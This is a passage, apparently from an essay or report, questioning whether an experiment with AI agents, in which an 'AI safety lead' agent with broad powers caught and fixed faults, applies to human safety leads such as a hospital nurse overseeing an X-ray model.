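There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to people. The agents were trained to follow instructions closely, which is partly why they kept to their own modules and why a single sentence in a prompt could change that. A person with a new title still has the same workload, the same boss and a career to think about. A human safety lead who finds a fault in a colleague's work, or delays a release that a commander wants, may also suffer for it, a risk the agents did not face. Because no one could punish the AI safety lead, its success came from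 a clear division of tasks rather than from accountability. The prospect of blame might make a human lead more careful, or it might encourage the lead to avoid looking for faults and everyone else to stop checking.

The AI safety lead also had powers that human safety leads often lack. It could run the whole program, read every file and repair a fault itself, whoever had caused it. Suppose the hospital named a nurse as safety lead for its X-ray model but did not show her the test results or let her delay a release. She would be responsible for the model, and the next inquiry would start with her, but she would lack the powers that made the AI agent useful.
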